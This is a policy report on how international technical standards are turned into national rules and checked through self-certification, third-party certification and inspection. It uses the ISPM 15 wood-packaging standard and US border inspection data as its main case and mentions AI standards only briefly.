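# Self-certification and inspection in the enforcement of international technical standards, and what they offer for AI safety standards

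## How does an international technical standard become a national rule, and how is compliance shown?

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to make, measure, label or manage something. Most standards are voluntary at first. Engineers, companies and public officials negotiate them in standards organisations, and firms follow them because customers expect it or because parts from different makers have to fit together. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) distinguishes technical standards, which cover matters such as interfaces, data formats and test procedures, from management standards, which cover how an organisation runs its processes and handles risk.

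A standard acquires legal force when a state writes it into its own rules. States often do this by citing the standard rather than copying its text, which lawyers call adoption or incorporation by reference. The state must then decide how to check compliance. It can accept the supplier's word, require a certificate from an outside body, itself approve the product before sale, or send inspectors. Governments have made this choice for decades with pallets, cars, medical devices and aircraft, and they now face it with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time.

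### From the international text to the national rule

International technical standards become national law through similar stages in most fields. Members of an international body propose a topic, experts draft a text, national authorities comment on it, and a governing assembly adopts it. Each state must then change its own law, because the international text does not by itself bind private firms.

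ISPM 15, the standard for pallets, crates and other wood packaging, took about two and a half years to go from the work programme to adoption. It belongs to the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty under which states cooperate against plant pests. According to the publication history in the IPPC's *Regulation of wood packaging material in international trade* (2009), the topic joined the work programme in October 1999, experts drafted the text in 2000 and 2001, and the Convention's governing commission adopted it in March 2002. The commission amended a treatment schedule in 2006, revised the whole standard in 2009 and changed the annexes again in 2013.

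In the United States, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) proposed a matching rule in May 2003 and received about 970 comments. It published the final rule, APHIS's *Importation of Wood Packaging Material* (2004), in September 2004, and the rule took effect a year later. The text now in force, eCFR's *General permits; articles that may be imported without a specific permit*, requires wood packaging to bear an IPPC-approved mark and to have undergone a treatment listed elsewhere in US regulations.

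### Fixed and current editions

Whoever drafts a regulation that cites a standard has to decide which edition the citation covers. *References to standards in regulations*, an explanatory page from the Croatian standards body HZN, classes references as dated, undated or general. A dated reference fixes one edition, an undated reference follows the standard through its revisions, and a general reference covers all the standards of a given body or field. Any of these can also be exclusive, which makes the standard the only lawful way to comply, or indicative, which makes it one way among several.

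When American federal agencies formally incorporate a standard by reference, they must use a dated reference. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), incorporation covers only the approved edition, not future revisions. The eCFR, the online version of the code, also requires the agency to state the publication's title, date and edition. The wood packaging rule is a mixture, since it names no edition for the mark, but the permitted treatments change only when APHIS amends its own list.

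Rules that cite a fixed edition of a standard are hard to keep current. Bremer (2013) explains that a US agency has to conduct a new rulemaking each time it wants to move the law to a revised standard. Rulemaking takes staff and time, and for some agencies statutes add further procedural steps. Meanwhile, the law still requires the old edition. The workplace safety regulator OSHA has complained that the standards in its rules quickly go out of date, and that employers then have trouble complying because the old texts are hard to obtain.

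Citing whichever edition is current would remove this burden. HZN lists this among the benefits of references, because technical progress then requires changes only to standards and not to regulations. Bremer nevertheless thinks the American prohibition is right. If the reference updates automatically, a vote in a private committee can change the law without public notice or comment, and firms may not know what binds them on a given day. It may also unconstitutionally transfer public power to a private organisation. Bremer's most practical objection is that an agency that has judged one edition to be in the public interest cannot be sure the next will be.

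The regulator must therefore choose between a rule that lags behind technical knowledge and one it does not fully control. Agencies can narrow the lag without giving up control if their staff take part in drafting. Bremer cites the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), whose employees join in the work of the North American Energy Standards Board. They learn of revisions early and can explain the agency's needs before the text is final. FERC must still adopt each new version by rulemaking, but it is less likely to be surprised by the changes.

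Both techniques also mean that people may have to pay to read the law. When Bremer wrote, the American toy safety standard cost $71, the international equivalent about $210 and the European one about $379. If a standard refers to other standards, readers may have to buy those too. In January 2012, Congress responded with a law that, from the following year, barred the federal pipeline safety agency from citing any document that was not free online. By autumn 2012, the agency had found no way to comply.

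Bremer opposes a general abolition of copyright in cited standards, arguing that sales pay for the drafting. In 2010, the standards organisation ASTM earned about $35.4 million of its $54 million operating revenue from publications and only about $2.1 million from membership fees. Read-only online access, which several organisations already offered, seemed to Bremer a workable compromise. However, it does not let outsiders download or print the standard they need to check a company's compliance.

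### Trade law and the presumption of conformity

States have a strong external reason to cite international standards instead of writing their own, and it comes mostly from two World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements. One of these, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, covers food safety and the health of animals and plants. Members must base their measures in these areas on international standards where they exist, and a measure that conforms to the standard is presumed legal. A member may set stricter protection if it has a scientific justification.

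The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers most other product rules and imposes a similar duty, except where the international standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) summarises this as a ban on departing from international standards for protectionist ends, and adds that countries do not always align with those standards in practice.

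When APHIS considered the wood packaging standard, more than 95 percent of the comments, most of them variants of one form letter, urged the agency to look for a more protective measure, such as phasing out raw wood in favour of plastic or manufactured wood. Another commenter warned that a ban without scientific justification would breach the WTO agreements. APHIS kept to the international text, partly because requiring substitutes would not have been the least restrictive measure available.

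Trade law does more to spread international standards than to ensure compliance with them. Neither WTO agreement requires a state to regulate, and the duty to follow international standards concerns the content of rules. A government that demands more than the standard must be ready to justify its reasons, but one that cites the standard and rarely inspects faces little risk under trade law, provided it treats foreign and domestic goods alike.

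Under European Union product law, following a standard is formally voluntary. The law sets "essential requirements" in general terms, and European standards bodies write detailed standards to match. Once the Official Journal of the European Union cites such a "harmonised" standard, it has a legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two of those bodies, describes this effect as a presumption of conformity: an organisation that shows it meets the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

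A supplier may ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance by other means, but it then has to persuade the authorities without the presumption of conformity. An authority can also rebut the presumption by showing that the product fails the legal requirement. Compliance with the standard does not settle every question of liability. Before the EU's AI Act was final, the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that a company whose product met the standards could still be liable for unlawful discrimination, even if its compliance gave it some protection in practice.

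### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Regulators and certifiers share a vocabulary, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain in the standard ISO/IEC 17000. Its central term is conformity assessment, the demonstration that a product, process, system, person or organisation fulfils specified requirements. The term also covers assessments with a negative result.

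Three kinds of parties can assess compliance. The first party is the organisation that supplies the product or service. The second party has an interest in it as a user, such as a manufacturer that audits its component suppliers. A third party is independent of both. Kuch and Kirmes, who work for the German national accreditation body, note in *AI Certification* that only third parties can certify in the strict sense of the standard. A supplier's own statement is a declaration, though it is commonly called "self-certification".

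The activities differ in what the assessor does:

- Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, such as the load at which a component breaks.
- Inspection is examination of the thing, site or process itself. In enforcement an authority does this, or someone acting on its behalf.
- Certification is a third party's attestation, after it has examined the evidence, that the object meets the requirements.
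- Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier, laboratory or inspection body is competent and impartial.
- Market surveillance consists of checks by authorities on products already on sale or in use.

A certificate covers only what the certifier assessed. A certifier can attest under one ISO/IEC standard that a company's management system is adequate, and under another that a particular product meets its requirements. Kuch and Kirmes treat these as separate certifications with separate procedures. A company may therefore hold a valid management certificate and still sell a product that no outsider has examined.

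They also distinguish a developer's own testing from testing for conformity assessment. A developer can use any method that helps improve the product, but a conformity test has to give comparable and reproducible results whoever runs it. It therefore needs an agreed quantity to measure, an agreed threshold and a validated procedure. Without these, an independent tester has to rely mostly on its own judgement.

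Accreditation bodies check the organisations that certify, test and inspect. CEN-CENELEC arranges the system in five levels. Level 5 covers the requirements for the product or organisation itself, level 4 the rules of particular certification schemes, and level 3 the general standards for activities such as product certification. Level 2 covers the competence of certifiers and laboratories, and level 1 the accreditation bodies that assess them. Even a simple product such as a pallet can involve a long chain of checks. APHIS's *Wood Packaging Material* explains that in the United States a lumber standards committee accredits inspection agencies under an agreement with APHIS, and a producer must enrol with one of these agencies before putting the international mark on a pallet.

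This chain also has a trade purpose. Kuch and Kirmes describe accreditation as the way one WTO member can recognise a foreign certifier's results as equivalent to those of its own certifiers, which spares companies from repeating costly assessments in every market. This relies on accreditors in different countries applying the same standards with similar rigour.

### Four ways of checking

States combine four models. The table shows the usual pattern, but national laws differ, most of all on fees and on the liability of certifiers and public authorities.

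| Model | Who examines what | When | Who usually pays | Who is usually liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The supplier tests its own product and keeps the evidence | Before sale | The supplier | The supplier |
| Third-party certification | An independent body examines the product, its design or the supplier's management system | Before sale, often with periodic follow-up | The supplier, through a fee to the certifier | The supplier; in some countries also a negligent certifier |
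| Official approval before sale | A public authority examines an application, test results or a specimen | Before sale, which is unlawful without approval | The supplier through fees, taxpayers for the rest | The supplier; the authority only in narrow circumstances |
| Official inspection | Inspectors examine goods, sites, operations or records | At a border, on the market or during use | Taxpayers, or the inspected firm through fees | The supplier, importer or operator |

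Self-certification, third-party certification and approval all produce evidence before the product reaches the buyer, but this evidence can become inaccurate if the maker later changes a component or skimps on production. Inspectors see the actual goods, but usually only a fraction of them, and often after the goods could already have caused harm. Most systems with a strong initial check therefore also have some market surveillance afterwards.

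In third-party certification, the company being examined usually chooses and pays the certifier, so a certifier known to be strict may lose business. Accreditation is supposed to counteract this by requiring certifiers to be impartial. An authority that approves products has less commercial reason to please the applicant, although it may depend on fees or on the industry's expertise.

The models can overlap. In the EU, a supplier may pay a private firm for something close to an official approval. A "notified body" is typically a private certifier that a member state has designated to perform assessments under EU law. Where the law requires one, Kuch and Kirmes explain, the supplier may affix the CE marking, which shows that the product may go on the EU market, only after a positive assessment.

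### How the European Union grades the checks

European legislators choose procedures from a set of "modules" in a 2008 decision instead of designing a new procedure for each product. CEN-CENELEC sets out the modules in full. The main ones are lettered A to H.

| Module | What the manufacturer does | What the notified body does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Controls design and production, and declares conformity | Nothing in the basic form |
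| B | Submits a design or specimen | Examines it and issues a type certificate; a further module must cover production |
| C | Controls production so that it matches the certified type | Nothing in the basic form |
| D | Runs a quality system for the production process | Assesses the quality system |
| E | Runs a quality system for final inspection and testing | Assesses the quality system |
| F | Makes products that match the certified type | Tests every product or a random sample |
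| G | Makes products that meet the legal requirements | Verifies every product |
| H | Runs a full quality system, from design to final testing | Assesses the quality system |

Numbered variants of the modules vary how much checking is required. Module A1 adds tests on each individual product to the manufacturer's own control, and A2 adds product checks at random intervals. Either a notified body or an accredited body within the manufacturer's own organisation may carry out these tests and checks, so they need not involve an outside body. Module H1 adds an examination of the product's design to the assessment of the quality system.

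Each product law specifies which modules a manufacturer may use, and riskier products generally require more involvement from a notified body. Under the Medical Device Regulations, hospitals that make devices only for their own use follow module A, while most devices that are or contain software are in classes that require a notified body. For machinery, the available modules depend on whether the regulation lists the machine in an annex. The EU AI Act draws on modules A and H1 for high-risk systems.

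The module letters do not run from the weakest check to the strongest, however. Under Module G, a notified body checks every product. Under Module H, it assesses the manufacturer's quality system and trusts the manufacturer to assess the products. This suits a manufacturer that constantly changes its designs, because type certificates could not keep up with the changes. The strength of the check then depends on whether a good quality system actually produces good products.

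### The case for self-certification and the case for outside checks

The usual arguments for self-certification are that it is cheaper and faster. The supplier knows the product best, has normally tested it already and does not have to wait for an outside certifier to become available. Authorities can assign their limited staff to suspicious products instead of reading files from every honest firm. Self-certification also makes responsibility clear, because a supplier that has signed its own declaration cannot point to a certifier's approval when something goes wrong. Under American law, manufacturers certify their own cars, while European authorities approve each vehicle type before sale.

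Mueller and Yoo make a related case for private standards in AI governance. They argue that people close to the technology write these standards, can revise them quickly and can apply them across borders. They concede that voluntary standards are open to industry capture and races to the bottom, but insist on comparing them with real governments, which have their own delays and gaps in expertise, rather than with an ideal regulator. The same reasoning applies to checking compliance, where a slow and badly informed approval may be less useful than a prompt declaration backed by a serious penalty.

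Self-certification deters cheating only if someone is likely to discover a false declaration and the supplier then loses more than it gained by cheating. These conditions are plausible when defects show up soon after sale, the harm is limited and the supplier can pay for it. They are much less plausible when harm is irreversible, appears years later or exceeds what the supplier could pay.

Outside checks are meant for those cases. The examiner does not profit from the sale and can stop a product before it does damage. In some fields, outside checks are also the only way to obtain evidence of compliance. APHIS observed in 2004 that port inspectors cannot verify many wood treatments after the fact, so it relied on marks and on the registration and auditing of treatment facilities. An importing country in that position depends on someone having checked the treatment when it was done.

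An outside check may add a fee and a delay without adding much knowledge if the certifier reads only the documents the supplier selected. Such a check can even make the supplier feel less responsible, because someone else has also signed the file.

### Where enforcement can fail

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a standard requires and what happens where it is formally in force. Three kinds of failure widen it, and a fourth can do harm even where there is no gap.

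A state's law may differ from the international standard it adopts. The state may exempt a favoured user, as the United States does by letting the Department of Defense import wood packaging without the international mark. It may also add national requirements, or keep an old edition in force for years after the international body has replaced it. Two countries can therefore both report that they have adopted the same standard but have rather different laws.

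Even a national rule that follows the standard faithfully achieves little if nobody checks the evidence of compliance, and small differences in a standard's wording affect how much checking it calls for. Under ISPM 15, plant protection authorities in exporting countries should supervise treatments, or at least audit or review them. Authorities in importing countries "may verify" compliance on arrival, so one that accepts every mark without inspection still complies with the standard.

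Breaches may also go unpunished after inspectors find them. An authority may lack the power to impose penalties, may not use the power it has, or may set fines so low that firms treat them as a business expense. Companies have an interest in keeping penalties weak. In a proceeding on standards for electric utilities, commenters asked the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) at least to confirm that it would not seek civil penalties for violations of standards it had merely incorporated by reference, but FERC refused.

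Finally, a supplier may meet the standard and harm may still occur, because the requirement was too weak or addressed the wrong danger. In 2004 APHIS accepted that methyl bromide, one of the two treatments in the international standard, does not work against some organisms deep in the wood, but judged that these were not usually significant pests in packaging. If such a judgement is wrong, more inspectors will not help, because they will find properly treated and correctly marked wood. The standard itself has to be improved, and this requires records of harm, since the problem will not appear in records of compliance.

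## How well does a mark of compliance predict compliance?

Wood packaging provides an unusually good test of whether a mark predicts compliance. Since 2003, US inspectors have searched the pallets and crates in randomly chosen shipments for live insects, and have recorded the clean shipments as well as the infested ones. Researchers can therefore measure how often wood with a compliance stamp contains live insects.

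### The treatments and the stamp

Raw wood can carry beetles, woodwasps, nematodes and fungi that attack living trees in the country where it arrives. ISPM 15 aims to make the wood safe before it leaves. The IPPC Secretariat's *Guide to the regulation of wood packaging material* (2023) sets out the requirements. Producers must remove most of the bark, before treatment if they fumigate the wood and either before or afterwards if they heat it. Leftover pieces may be any length if they are no more than 3 cm wide, and wider pieces may cover up to 50 square centimetres each. The wood must also undergo one of four treatments:

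- Conventional heat (code HT) must bring the wood to at least 56 °C for 30 continuous minutes, all the way through to the core.
- Dielectric heat (DH), from microwaves or radio waves, must bring it to at least 60 °C throughout for one minute.
- Fumigation with methyl bromide (MB) takes at least 24 hours at 10 °C or more.
- Fumigation with sulphuryl fluoride (SF) takes 24 hours at 30 °C or more, or 48 hours at 20 °C or more.

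Dielectric heat and sulphuryl fluoride were added later. Producers may not fumigate wood more than 20 cm thick, because the gas might not reach the middle. Plywood, particle board and wood up to 6 mm thick are exempt, since borers are unlikely to survive in them.

The stamp consists of the IPPC symbol, a two-letter country code, a code for the firm and a treatment code. It must be permanent, which rules out paper tags. It need not include a date, although Italy requires a lot number and year beside it. Companies can reuse a sound pallet indefinitely without treating it again, and its stamp remains valid even if the firm that applied it has since lost its authorisation. An inspector in Miami may therefore be reading a stamp for a treatment done years ago in a country unconnected with the current cargo.

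### Who may stamp, and who checks

The ISPM 15 stamp is a supervised mark, though it looks like self-certification because the company that heats the wood often applies the stamp itself. A company may use the stamp only if its country's plant protection authority has authorised it and given it a code, and the authority can suspend the company and seize its stamps.

Some authorities supervise firms by auditing every one themselves, some hire others to visit the sites, and others rely on private certification bodies, with or without an accreditation body above them. In each case, the auditors review the firm's procedures and records and then visit the plant. They check that the firm keeps treated and untreated wood apart, and they compare the amount of raw wood it bought with the amount it stamped, which can expose a firm that stamps more wood than it treats.

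An audit still covers only a small part of what a plant does. The IPPC Secretariat contrasts auditing with supervision in the strict sense, which would mean watching the work continuously. In Canada, the EU, New Zealand and the United States, highly mechanised plants commonly stamp the wood before it goes into the kiln. The authority then depends on the plant's own procedures to keep stamped but untreated pallets from leaving the yard.

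Authorities in importing countries should accept the stamp in place of a certificate. Their inspectors check the stamp, any remaining bark and any repairs, and look for signs of live insects, such as fresh sawdust or exit holes. A missing stamp is easy to spot. The Secretariat describes a case in which a forklift damaged a treated crate at a port and the shipper, unaware of the rule, replaced it with an unmarked one. The importing country refused the consignment.

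Inspectors still cannot test whether a piece of wood has been heated or fumigated. Researchers have looked for a way to do so, but *Wood borer detection rates on wood packaging materials entering the United States* (Haack, Hardin and colleagues, 2022) reports that no effective test exists. An inspector who doubts a well-made stamp can write to the authority of the country named on it, or look for insects in the wood.

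### What random inspections found up to 2009

*Effectiveness of the International Phytosanitary Standard ISPM No. 15 on Reducing Wood Borer Infestation Rates* (Haack, Britton and colleagues, 2014) was the first large comparison. It used nearly 35,000 random inspection records from October 2003 to September 2009. Excluding Canada, whose packaging was exempt, about 72 percent of consignments carried the stamp in late 2005 and nearly 98 percent in 2009.

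Infestation fell much less. Before the United States adopted the standard, inspectors found live bark- or wood-boring insects in 0.17 to 0.25 percent of consignments. Afterwards, they found them in 0.11 to 0.12 percent of stamped consignments, a fall of 36 to 52 percent. The researchers also left China out of this comparison, because the United States had required treatment of Chinese packaging since 1998.

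These ranges reflect two choices in the analysis. The United States introduced the standard in phases, so the researchers tried both September 2005 and July 2006 as the dividing line. They also ran the comparison with and without Mexico, the source of 41 percent of the remaining records. Only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant, even at the lenient 0.1 level the researchers chose because infestation is so rare. That comparison used the earlier date, excluded Mexico, and included 9 infested consignments from before the change and 15 from after.

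The true effect could therefore be somewhat larger or smaller than the estimates, but it is unlikely to have been very large, because a 90 percent fall would almost certainly have shown up in a sample of this size. The 2002 standard was meant to achieve a fall on that scale, since its stated goal was to "practically eliminate" the risk from most of the pests it targeted. A master's thesis on the Chilean port of San Antonio, which Haack and colleagues reanalysed, found a similar result. Infestation there fell by 47 percent after Chile adopted the standard, from 0.18 to 0.10 percent, but this fall was not significant either.

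Inspectors had about a 99.9 percent chance of finding no borers in a stamped consignment, but the chance was already about 99.8 percent before the standard. Most wood is free of borers even if untreated, so a clean inspection is weak evidence that the wood was treated.

The inspection records are compatible with very different rates of missed treatment, depending on how often untreated wood is infested. A rough calculation assumes that treatment kills every borer and that nothing reinfests the wood. Stamped wood was infested about half to three-fifths as often as packaging from before September 2005, so if all the earlier packaging was untreated, about half or more of the stamped wood had never been properly treated. But some exporters were already treating their packaging before 2005, so wholly untreated wood was probably infested more often than the earlier figures suggest. A New Zealand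 survey from 1989 to 1991 found live insects in 4.3 percent of consignments. If that is the right rate for untreated wood, less than 3 percent of the stamped wood had missed its treatment.

### What happened after 2009

The 2022 study extended the series to 2020. It added China and used 2003–2004 as its baseline, so its rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. From 2006 on, it counted only stamped packaging. Inspectors found borers in 180 of 87,571 consignments, or 0.21 percent. The table gives the percentage of infested consignments in each period, and an asterisk marks a fall from 2003–2004 that is significant at the 0.1 level.

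| Consignments | 2003–2004 | 2005–2006 | 2007–2009 | 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.34 | 0.13* | 0.18* | 0.22 |
| General containerised sea cargo | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Italian tiles | 0.62 | 0.00* | 0.04* | 0.23 |
| Perishable goods | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.06* | 0.12 |
| From China | 1.26 | 0.58 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| From Italy | 0.72 | 0.00* | 0.10* | 0.23* |
| From Mexico | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.08* | 0.04* |

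Compared with the baseline, the overall rate was 61 percent lower while the standard was being introduced, then 47 percent lower, and finally 36 percent lower. The last reduction narrowly missed being statistically significant. The improvement shrank even though the 2009 revision had made the standard stricter and more than 98 percent of packaging by then carried the stamp.

Infestation did not fall significantly in general containerised cargo, the broadest of the three survey programmes. It did not fall significantly in consignments from China either, but that comparison is a poor measure of what ISPM 15 achieved, because the baseline was 2 infested consignments out of 159 and dates from a time when the United States already required treatment. The later Chinese figures are more informative, because they show that infestation was still over three times the overall rate after more than a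 decade of compulsory treatment.

The country code on the stamp is more informative than the presence of the stamp. In 2010–2020, inspectors found borers in about 1 percent of stamped consignments from Turkey and 0.04 percent of those from Mexico. Costa Rica's rate rose from 0.07 percent before 2010 to 0.67 percent afterwards. Some of this variation probably comes from differences in local trees, insects and cargo, since nearly all the Mexican detections were in shipments of perishable goods, while the Turkish ones were mostly in shipments of products such as stone and tiles. Borers were also about five times as common in crates as in pallets. But Haack and colleagues also consider it possible that countries using the same stamp differ widely in how well they enforce the standard.

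### Why live insects turn up in stamped wood

A producer who fraudulently stamps untreated wood saves the cost of treatment, and the packaging looks the same as treated packaging. Nobody knows how common this is worldwide, because each country audits its own producers. An importing authority can't rely on published lists of authorised firms, because the lists are often out of date and a firm missing from one may have been authorised when it stamped the pallet.

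**Failed treatment.** An honest operator can also fail to treat wood properly. If a temperature probe does not reach the centre of the wood, or if hot air leaks in around it, the display shows 56 °C before the centre is that hot. Badly stacked wood can leave cold pockets in the kiln, and fumigant can spread unevenly. In 2014, Haack and colleagues presumed that such mistakes were more likely in countries that do not require outside accreditation of treatment plants, but they had no data to test this.

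**Pests that survive correct treatment.** The heat schedule was designed around the pinewood nematode, a microscopic worm that kills pines, and the 2001 draft stated that some other pests tolerate more heat. Experiments have since confirmed this. The US Forest Service's *Heat Treatment Kills Most, but Not All, Wood Borers in Wood Packaging Material* describes tests on logs from naturally infested trees. A few borers survived 30 minutes at a core temperature of 56 °C, but none survived 30 minutes at 60 °C. Hotter air in the chamber also killed more borers. ISPM 15 sets no minimum air temperature, so two treatment facilities can follow the standard exactly and kill different shares of the insects.

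Some insects infest wood after treatment, especially where bark remains. The researchers reduced this problem by not counting termites and powderpost beetles, which readily infest treated wood. The 2009 limits on bark also seem to have helped. The share of packaging with any bark fell from 2.3 to 1.2 percent. Among the bark and ambrosia beetles that inspectors could identify closely, the share of true bark beetles, which develop under bark, fell from 100 percent in 2003–2006 to 23 percent in 2010–2020. The rest were ambrosia beetles, which live deeper in the wood, though a few may still have arrived after treatment.

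**Repair with untreated wood.** A repairer may replace up to about a third of a pallet without treating the whole pallet again, as long as each new piece is treated and stamped or made of an exempt material such as plywood. *Exploring pest mitigation research and management associated with the global wood packaging supply chain* (Greenwood, Coyle and colleagues, 2023) identifies repair as one of the points where pests can get back into the chain. An untreated board may end up in a stamped pallet. Stamped boards also end up in untreated pallets, which then look compliant. Authorities could require full treatment after every repair, but the IPPC Secretariat warns that this might drive repairers out of the certification system and into fraud.

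Nobody knows how much each cause contributes. The US monitoring programme does not record which treatment code was on an infested piece, so researchers cannot separate failed heat treatment from failed fumigation. The mix of causes matters because better policing would help against forgery and careless repairs, but pests that survive 56 °C would require a hotter treatment.

### Penalties without proof of fault

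The United States introduced its sanctions gradually. From September 2005, it only notified importers and the exporting country's authority of violations. From February 2006, it could refuse a shipment or have the offending packaging removed and sent back. Since July 2006, goods in offending packaging have had to leave the country with it. US Customs and Border Protection can also impose fines. It used to do so only after five violations in a year, but since November 2017 it has been able to impose a fine for a single documented violation.

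US penalty guidance counts live infestation as proof that the wood was not treated, even if it is stamped. The IPPC Secretariat is more cautious and advises inspectors to identify the insect and consider its stage of life and the age of the packaging before concluding that anyone broke the rules. Live longhorned beetles or woodwasps may indicate failed treatment, failed certification or fraud, but termites and carpenter ants do not indicate non-compliance.

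The American presumption is wrong in some cases, as the Forest Service's own experiments show. An importer can buy correctly treated crates and still be fined because a pest survived the treatment. But the presumption has a good practical justification. Without a test for treatment, an agency that had to prove forgery or a faulty kiln in another country could rarely impose a fine. The presumption also gives importers a reason to drop suppliers whose wood keeps arriving infested, since the importer pays the fine whether the fault lies with the producer or with the standard.

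There is little evidence on whether the tougher policy has reduced infestation. In the 2022 study, detections came from fewer countries each year after 2018, and a surge of borers in Italian tile shipments that began in 2015 ended around the same time. That fits a deterrent effect, but Haack and colleagues did not test for one and could not explain the surge. Their data also stop in 2020, only three years after the change. Greenwood and colleagues cite a 2021 official estimate that targeted inspections find about 300 wood-boring and bark beetles a year. Inspectors choose those shipments for their risk, so the estimate does not provide an infestation rate to compare with earlier years.

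### Is a partial reduction good enough?

Someone could accept all these figures and still consider ISPM 15 a success. No treatment that is affordable for pallets will kill every pest, and halving the risk may be worth a short heat treatment. The IPPC Secretariat says the standard balances reducing risk with minimizing restrictions on trade, and that savings on inspections, certificates and delays have generally exceeded the cost of treatment. In 2009, the IPPC's members also lowered the official goal from practically eliminating the risk of most of these pests to reducing it significantly. But Greenwood and colleagues point out that the standard has never specified how many pests may survive, so there is no agreed number by which to judge it.

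The measured reduction may also understate the real one. If exporters began treating their wood in anticipation of the rules, part of the benefit came before the American records begin in 2003. Infestation in every later period was more than 95 percent lower than the 4.3 percent in the old New Zealand survey, but this compares different countries and decades, and the survey may not have been typical. Inspectors may also have become better at finding borers, which would hide some of the progress.

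The method of counting could hide progress too, because the monitoring programme records a consignment as infested whether it contains one insect or a thousand. The 2022 study illustrates this with the emerald ash borer, an Asian beetle that kills ash trees. A 40-foot container full of infested pallets could hold up to 1,672 larvae. If only one pallet were infested and treatment killed 95 percent of its larvae, about two would be left. Both containers would count as one infested consignment, although two insects are far less likely to find each other and start a population.

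Growth in trade may have offset the fall in the infestation rate. In 2014, Haack and colleagues estimated that, at an infestation rate of 0.1 percent, about 13,000 infested containers still entered the United States each year. The number of containers arriving grew by 68 percent between 2003 and 2020. If packaging grew at the same rate and the surveyed cargo was typical, an infestation rate 36 percent below the baseline would still leave the number of infested consignments about 8 percent above its starting level. The standard may well have prevented a much larger increase.

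The most important measure is how many foreign insects settle in American forests. In 2022, Haack and colleagues noted that few new wood borers appeared to have become established in the previous decade, and they took the apparent decline since the late 1990s and early 2000s as a sign that ISPM 15 was helping. But such populations usually go unnoticed for years. An infestation of Asian longhorned beetles discovered in South Carolina in 2020 was already at least seven years old. Some of the insects that arrived in stamped wood during the 2010s may therefore have established populations that nobody had found by 2022.

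## How much inspection is needed, and what do inspection records show?

The infestation rates for stamped wood packaging come from a monitoring programme of only about 6,000 inspections a year. US inspectors find far more pests in their ordinary work, but nobody can calculate an infestation rate from those finds, because inspectors choose those shipments differently and don't record the clean ones.

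### Two databases of the same border

APHIS records ordinary finds in a database called PestID. According to Haack and colleagues, by January 2014 it held more than 2.5 million records from over 300 ports, going back to 1984. Each record describes an interception, which occurs when an inspector discovers a breach at a border or another checkpoint. Inspectors choose the shipments they consider risky, and they make no entry in PestID when they find nothing. They may also stop searching a shipment after finding the first quarantine pest.

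If interceptions double from one year to the next, pests may have become more common, trade may have grown, or inspectors may have opened more crates or chosen them better. Interceptions of borers from Mexico rose sharply after the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect in 1994 and inspectors began to pay more attention to Mexican wood. The discovery of an Asian species of longhorned beetle in New York in 1996 led regulators to concentrate on wood packaging, and records of longhorned beetles then increased. Haack and colleagues attribute changes in the ranking of source countries mostly to such shifts in trade and policy.

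Ranking countries by number of interceptions can give a misleading picture of whose consignments are most often infested. Between 1984 and 2008, Mexico accounted for 3,284 of the 13,768 interceptions of borers in wood packaging, more than twice as many as China. But random inspections in 2007–2009 found borers about 14 times as often in Chinese consignments as in Mexican ones. The periods differ, but an official who assigned inspectors by the number of past interceptions could easily have sent them to the wrong ports.

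The second database, Agriculture Quarantine Inspection Monitoring (AQIM), estimates the rate at which prohibited material arrives at the border, which APHIS calls the approach rate. Officers choose shipments at random, search each one completely and record the result even when they find nothing. A count of seizures, by contrast, mostly measures how busy the inspectors were. APHIS's *Agricultural Quarantine Inspection Monitoring (AQIM) Handbook* (2024) traces the database to a 1993 law that requires federal agencies to measure the results of their programmes.

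Under Agriculture Quarantine Inspection Monitoring (AQIM), 49 ports randomly inspect wood packaging. Each participating seaport picks two 40-foot containers a week for each of its surveys, so the number of inspections stays about the same when trade grows (Haack et al., 2022). AQIM does not cover packaging around goods shipped outside containers, so its rates do not apply to all cargo.

PestID is still the better source on which insects arrive and with what goods, because it contains many more finds. AQIM inspections found only 50 infested consignments in their first six years. The international rules on sampling, IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), allow targeted sampling when the sole purpose is to find pests, but they don't allow any statistical inference from it.

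### The chance of finding a violation

Suppose a share r of all consignments violates the standard and an inspector opens n of them at random. Each one has a chance of 1 − r of being clean, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one finding is therefore:

1 − (1 − r)^n

From 2010 to 2020, inspectors found borers in 0.22 percent of stamped consignments. At that rate, and if inspectors never miss an infested consignment, 100 inspections give only a 20 percent chance of finding at least one. Raising the chance to 95 percent takes about 1,360 inspections.

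Inspectors miss some pests because borers live inside the wood and people make mistakes. The IPPC advises authorities not to assume perfect detection, and gives the example of an 80 percent chance of spotting the pest in an infested item. If d is the chance of detection, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − rd)^n. The table shows how many inspections are then needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one finding.

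| True violation rate | Inspections needed, perfect detection | Inspections needed, 80 percent detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.22% | 1,361 | 1,701 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

Nobody knows how likely inspectors are to detect wood borers in an infested consignment. Haack and colleagues note that estimating this would require a leakage survey, in which officials search consignments again after they have passed inspection. The 0.22 percent is therefore the rate at which inspectors found borers, and the true infestation rate is probably higher. If inspectors missed one infested consignment in five, the true rate was about 0.28 percent.

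Shipment size matters little in these calculations, as long as the sample is a small part of the shipment. Inspecting a fixed percentage is therefore a poor rule. If 5 percent of the boxes in a shipment are infested, a 2 percent sample has about a 10 percent chance of including an infested box when the shipment has 100 boxes (a sample of 2), but is almost certain to include one when it has 10,000 (a sample of 200). In slides comparing sampling methods, APHIS warned that infestation rates from 2 percent samples "are not true" and cannot demonstrate effectiveness.

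In *Risk Based Sampling*, NAPPO, the plant protection organisation for North America, judged that more than ten years after the international standards on inspection and sampling were adopted, authorities' implementation of them had fallen short of expectations.

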